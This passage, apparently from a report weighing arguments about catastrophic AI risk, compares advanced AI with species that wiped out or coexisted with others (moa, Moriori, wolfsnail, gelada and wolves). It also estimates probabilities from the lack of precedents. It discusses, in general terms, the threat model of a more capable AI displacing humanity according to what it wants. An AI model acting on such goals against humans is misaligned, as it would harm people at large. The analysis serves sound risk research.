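In a few cases in the record, people chose the newcomer. Officials released the rosy wolfsnail to control a pest without checking carefully what else it would eat. But people have also bred dogs and cattle for thousands of years to be easy to live with, and have mostly succeeded. Each comparison tells us only a little about advanced AI, because nobody trained the wolfsnail and no breeder has tried to tame an animal more intelligent than the breeder.

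Developers also train AI on human writing, so it may think much more like people than any other species does. That could help people understand it, but similarity has been poor protection in the past. The Māori invaders and the Moriori shared recent ancestors, and the Ngogo chimpanzees had grown up with the neighbours they killed.

### How often unlike agents live together

The softer sceptical argument from the first section is that agents with conflicting goals usually find some way to coexist, through mutualism, avoidance or indifference. In mutualism, both sides gain. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, and the wolves leave the young alone and catch rodents more easily. In avoidance, keeping away is easier than fighting, as with swimmers and jellyfish. In indifference, one side ignores the other, as people ignore most plankton. Greater ability makes it easier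 to destroy a rival but also easier to avoid or trade with one, so on this view it gives no reason to expect more catastrophes.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that people don't trade with ants largely because the two can't communicate. People and AI can already communicate, so that obstacle to trade doesn't apply to them.

Most pairs of species coexist. But most of those pairs want different things and rarely meet, so this is weak evidence about two species that compete for the same land or energy. Indifference is also the least comforting of the three, because a species that people ignore is safe only until they want its habitat. Many of the extinctions in this report were side effects of people pursuing other goals.

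Human history gives mixed evidence on the claim about ability. Extinctions rose as people spread and acquired better tools, so greater ability did change the balance. But since 1993 people have probably saved more bird and mammal species than have died out. Conservation requires surveys, captive breeding and rat poison, which nobody had when the moa died out. It also requires people who want the animals to survive. A more capable AI's actions would likewise depend on what it wanted, which is the subject of Ngo's second and third premises.

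### What a missing precedent is worth

Critics are right that nobody has documented a clear case of a wild animal wiping out a less intelligent species without human help. How much this counts against a warning about AI depends on what the warning predicts about animals.

Suppose researchers have studied 20 pairs of nonhuman species in which one is clearly more intelligent. If any clear lead in intelligence gave a 10% chance that the less intelligent species would be wiped out, the chance of finding no case would be 0.9^20, or 12%. If only a lead as large as the human one is dangerous, we would expect to find no case. Someone who began by thinking the two claims equally likely should now give the first an 11% chance. But if researchers would recognise only one in fifty of the cases that occurred, the chance of finding none under the first claim rises to 96%, so finding none would hardly favour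 either claim.

Most people who worry about AI hold the second claim, so the lack of nonhuman cases is little evidence against their view. It doesn't support their view either. The claim predicts that only *Homo sapiens* has wiped out less intelligent species, but people formed it already knowing that humans had done so.

A long run of harmless novelties is a different kind of evidence. Freitas-Groff counts past inventions that seemed threatening and notes that none has caused human extinction. Under the starting assumption he uses, after n harmless inventions the estimated chance that the next one is fatal is

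0.5 / (n + 1)

Seven harmless inventions give an estimate of about 6%, and eighty give about 0.6%. His own estimates run from 0.61% to 6.33%, partly because he counts both single inventions and broad categories. He warns that such numbers depend heavily on the starting assumption, because nobody can have observed a fatal case.

Past rates are a weaker guide when something new arrives, whether they suggest safety or danger. By 1200, moa had survived every predator for millions of years, but nothing in that history resembled people with dogs and fire. The moa is an example chosen in hindsight, though. Many new arrivals on islands did little harm, and a prediction that each would be fatal would nearly always have been wrong. The specific differences between AI and earlier cases therefore matter more, which makes the disputes over robots and training more informative than further examples of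 extinct birds.

Ngo borrows a comparison from Russell to distinguish how likely the argument is to be right from how seriously people should take it. If a message from space announced that aliens would land within a century, people could doubt both the message and the aliens' hostility and still work hard to prepare. Ngo warns against extending this reasoning to every risk, however small. He writes that if the chance of an AI catastrophe were far below 1%, the arguments for it would probably contain some basic confusion, which people should clear up first.
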